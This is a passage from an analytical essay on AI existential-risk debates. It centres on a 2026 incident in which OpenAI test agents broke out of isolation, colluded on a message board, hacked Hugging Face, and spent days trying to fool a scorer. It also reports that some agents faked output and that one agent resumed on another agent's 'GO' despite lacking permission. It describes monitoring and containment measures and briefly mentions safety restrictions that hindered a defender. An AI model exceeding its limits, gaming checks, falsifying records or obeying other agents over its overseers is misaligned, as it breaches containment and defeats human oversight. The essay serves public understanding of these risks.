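Some critics object to doomsday talk because of its effects. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that it distracts the public from surveillance, job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He follows Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging organization Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. He also argues that fear of superintelligence misdirects money and political attention, helps large companies present themselves as the only people who can keep AI safe, and makes present harms seem acceptable if tolerating them helps avoid a future apocalypse. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, also want more attention on how companies and governments use AI today.

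These could be good reasons to change what newspapers print or what parliaments discuss, but they aren't reasons to think that a superintelligence would be safe. AI could be harming people now and still kill them later. Suppose a factory owner talks constantly about the risk of an earthquake so that nobody will inspect his wiring. Inspectors should look at the wiring, but his motives aren't evidence about the risk of an earthquake.

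Motives do matter when the only evidence is somebody's word. If an executive profits from seeming to control a dangerous technology, readers have reason to discount the executive's claim that it is dangerous. But they can examine the argument about red barns and unintended goals without trusting anybody. People worried about monopolies and people worried about extinction might also support the same policy, such as a limit on how much computing power one company controls.

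Nick Bostrom answers the book with an argument about which risks are worth taking. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he points out that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence, and that superintelligence might be able to change this. A person could accept this argument and still think that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone.

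El Louadi also gives empirical evidence that bears on whether the conclusion is true. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement or lethal misalignment, and that returns to AI research were shrinking. To support the claim about shrinking returns, he noted that annual gains on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But scores on that test can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. His point about self-improvement has weakened since METR's study of Anthropic, although people at Anthropic still direct the work.

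## The agent break-ins and public warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. An agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it, so it can work for days without human input. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from AI having goals that nobody chose, and the incident gave researchers a large record of agents pursuing something their developers hadn't intended. By September, employees of AI companies were warning that AI might kill everyone, while sceptics replied that the summer's events had exposed careless engineering.

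### Agents with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in the customer versions. OpenAI gave the agents no internet access and intended them to work separately.

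On 8 July a stuck agent left a request for help in a software store that the other agents could also reach, and they began to reply. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were running an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

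Impossible tasks seem to have been an important trigger. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more risks they took.

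OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but it later changed its account. METR's investigation found that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the work. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. Many then spent days looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

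It matters a little that these agents had a different motive from a student who steals the answers. The student wants to hand in correct answers, but the agents already had them and were trying to influence the examiner. Neither motive involves hatred of people or a wish for power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

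Some agents read the message board, wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to join in. One recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and stopped, but resumed when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but the investigators say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. The counts could be somewhat wrong, but the general account is well supported.

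### Discovery and response

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and had found no tampering with its public models. It didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

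By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets there.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. Agents first used an unauthorised message board during training in May, and an internal team noticed the activity late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the security team rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. Agents had a new message board running by 8 July.

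After the discovery, OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused some of its training. It also made several lasting changes:

- It is isolating test environments more strictly and restricting their access to the internet.
- Other software must now monitor the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests.
- For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
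- New training rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust instructions from other agents.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran this check when it already knew what to look for. Monitoring also depends on an accurate record. More than 7% of the transcripts in METR's investigation contained output that an agent had faked. Every case was a small and obvious trial, though, and the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer. Summarizing the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

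Two companies besides OpenAI have reported break-ins by their models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real organisations during security tests. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, links to coverage that puts the number at three. Meta has said that one of its models hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios. Similar behaviour at three companies makes it less likely that a single odd model or one careless team was to blame.

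### Unintended goals, or bad locks?

People alarmed by the incident point out that these systems were far from superintelligent, yet did something their developers neither asked for nor wanted. OpenAI found that training had probably made this behavior worse. In one training run, models increasingly probed the limits of their environment and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but used a security flaw to copy the original and received a high score. This is the red barn problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

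Jon Crowcroft of the University of Cambridge sees "incompetence on both sides". He told Live Science that engineers isolate software all the time. He and his colleagues built a system that lets people work safely on confidential health records, and Britain's financial regulator has long run trading programs in a secure environment. These examples are evidence that isolation can work, but a trading program doesn't spend days looking for unknown flaws in its container. Crowcroft also said the agents had reached no confidential data, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that they reached private code and credentials. The investigators told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

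Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, call the break-in "a gross failure of security governance" and say the phrase "going rogue" shifts blame from OpenAI's engineers to the technology. They argue that AI models have no goals of their own, because a person supplies the goal and the software has to feed it back to the model at every step. They add that the model learned nothing from the break-in and was identical afterwards.

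Riemer and Peter are right that the model's weights didn't change, but the agents still learned as a group, because some left notes on the message board and others started from those notes. The goal's outside origin also matters less than they suggest. OpenAI gave the agents the goal of solving a security exercise, and hundreds of them ended up attacking another company to study a scorer.

Several academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* take a position between these two. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London calls the behaviour "specification gaming", meaning satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, and says researchers have documented it for years. That history makes the incident less mysterious, but it is still worrying because nobody has fixed the problem.

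The two explanations are compatible. If a bank leaves its vault open and a cashier takes the money, the bank has failed at security, but its managers should still ask why the cashier took it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI reached much the same view and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Gary Marcus thinks OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's later tests partly support him: adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But these safeguards may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If they cut the share of agents that misbehave from 2% to 0.02%, about six agents in a test of 30,000 would still misbehave, and in July one agent was enough to start the message board.

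### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The incident provides evidence about some steps in the doomsday argument and almost none about others.

| Step | What happened in July | What remains untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI pursues unintended goals | Agents worked on the scorer instead of the task | Whether such goals last beyond a single test |
| It escapes its limits | Agents reached the internet and two companies' systems | Whether they could do so with every safeguard on |
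| Copies work together | Hundreds divided up the work, though some refused and others got in each other's way | Whether a group would stay united against people |
| It deceives people | Agents tried to falsify records, mainly to fool software | Long, deliberate deception of people |
| People can't stop it | Both companies stopped the activity on their systems | What a system would do if it expected to be stopped and had prepared |
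| Nearly everyone dies | Nothing comparable | The whole step |

The first three rows should worry anyone who had assumed that AI would stay within its instructions until it was much more intelligent. They also weaken El Louadi's argument that lethal misalignment was purely speculative, though the July misalignment wasn't lethal. The doomsday conclusion needs the most support in the last two rows, where the incident provides very little. The agents made a basic mistake about the scorer and wasted days on it, which isn't how Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to behave.

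Nobody has established exactly why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models and reproduce the behaviour. The researchers could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it did, OpenAI might have an easy fix, but if it kept returning in new forms, the case for alarm would be much stronger.

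### The warnings of September

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

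Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon in agreement and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports.

Critics suspected the warnings were marketing, since a company may look more valuable if it seems to be building something terrifyingly powerful. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received his shares, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but considered it reckless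 to dismiss people who had seen unreleased models.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A chief executive can support all three without thinking that disaster is nearly certain.

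### Two different doubts

Some sceptics doubt that superintelligence is near, and others doubt that it would kill everyone. Their arguments have little in common, though newspapers often group the two together.

The computer scientist Cal Newport belongs to the first group. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that many technical breakthroughs would have to come first. He dismisses as an old futurist idea the hope that AI will make those breakthroughs itself. METR's later study of Anthropic makes that dismissal harder to defend. Marcus doubts that anything worth calling a singularity will happen this decade. Jensen Huang, who dismisses the singularity, also belongs to this group.

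In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few restrictions that runs for days without supervision. He wants companies to stop making these agents more powerful and says stopping would cost them almost nothing. His safety argument is sensible, but his claim about the cost is doubtful, because customers would pay a lot for an agent that could finish several days' work alone, even without hacking tools. Marcus has called for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products. Both men therefore want stronger action than many people who take superintelligence seriously do.

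The second group questions how AI would kill everyone. Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η Tεχνητή Nοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα;* summarises a CNN analysis in which experts discussed possible routes. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a much more advanced AI could manipulate people into doing dangerous biological work for it. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in computer science and microbiology, answered that biology demands great precision and special conditions, and that laboratories and their suppliers already have strict controls. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that nuclear systems are largely cut off from the internet. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, needed somebody to carry it in.

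These are serious obstacles, and people who assume that intelligence makes them disappear should explain how. But somebody carried Stuxnet in, and Larsen worries that an AI could persuade people to act for it. Soares says the turning point would be an AI that could build its own factories, power supply and machines. Today's robots are nowhere near that, so his scenario depends on a system that doesn't exist. Xing and Khlaaf have good reasons to doubt particular routes in the near future, but they haven't shown that a superintelligence couldn't find any route.

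The two doubts also depend on different evidence. If AI began doing original research on its own, Newport and Marcus should change their minds about timing, but Xing could reasonably keep his view of biology.

### Where experts' arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of such disputes in Lex Fridman podcast interviews recorded between 2018 and March 2026. They used three language models to break each guest's opinions about AI risk into a conclusion and its premises. They then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, pair by pair, and identified the root disagreements, meaning those that didn't follow from another disagreement.

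| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest concerned definitions. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do and what would happen next. Values play a small part in the disagreement, presumably because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible.

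The arguments on each side also fall into clusters. Among the optimistic arguments, ten were doubts about timing, on the grounds that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Another six were doubts about fatality, on the grounds that AI is designed rather than evolved and so lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. Among the pessimistic arguments, 14 were about a misaligned superintelligence whose goals had no place for people, and 11 were about technology outrunning human oversight. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as "emergence versus design", meaning whether AI is a process that will surprise its makers or an artefact they can control.

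The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems helping to defend people from bad ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, replies that nobody can recover from extinction. They agree about how capable today's AI is, so another benchmark result would do little to settle their argument.

The method is limited because podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts and language models decided what counted as a disagreement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that tests the extraction more than the comparisons. The interviews also ended before the July break-in. The break-in supports both sides of "emergence versus design", because nobody designed the message board but OpenAI decided to run the test without its usual safeguards.

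### Is it too late to wait for proof?

When sceptics demand proof, pessimists often reply that it would come too late to be useful, which is a fair objection. The summer's events add a practical reason not to wait, which is that people may not act even on a clear warning. OpenAI had warning signs for about two months and let the tests continue.

But the reply includes no estimate of how likely the disaster is, and a modest probability can be enough to justify precautions. Suppose that a one-year pause in AI development would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is, but would also lead to two million deaths by delaying new medicines by a year. With eight billion people alive, the average number of lives saved is the probability of extinction × 0.1 × 8 billion.

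| Probability of extinction without a pause | Average number of lives saved | Lives lost to the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 2 million |
| 1% | 8 million | 2 million |
| 10% | 80 million | 2 million |
| 95% | 760 million | 2 million |

On these invented figures, the pause is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.25%. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% would be enough. Hubinger's 10% is forty times the threshold, though still far from certainty. Because a pause can be worthwhile even if doom is unlikely, a call for one doesn't show that doom is likely.

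Sceptics can fairly reply that the other numbers are guesses too. If the pause reduced the risk by only a hundredth, the probability would have to exceed 2.5%. If careful companies stopped while a reckless one carried on, a pause could even increase the risk, in which case a higher probability of extinction would make the pause look worse. Anyone could also use the calculation to demand action by imagining a large enough disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, and it is easy to invent a hundred such disasters. The multiplication is worthless without some evidence for the probability.

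Precautions can also do harm. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, says Hugging Face tried to use American AI models against the attack, but their safety restrictions got in the way, so it turned to Chinese open-source models. Critics also think strict rules would mainly help the big companies that can afford to follow them. The objection about present harms also applies, since Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments are spending their political energy on hypothetical systems.

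The more expensive or disruptive a precaution is, the more evidence it should therefore require. Better monitoring of agents would be worth paying for even if the risk of extinction were zero, because it could have protected Hugging Face. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said in September that they planned a bill to ban superintelligence, CBS News reports. Coxon thinks a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities may eventually be necessary, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. Such a ban could delay useful medicines and would be hard to enforce in every country, so it needs much better evidence than monitoring does, though not proof.
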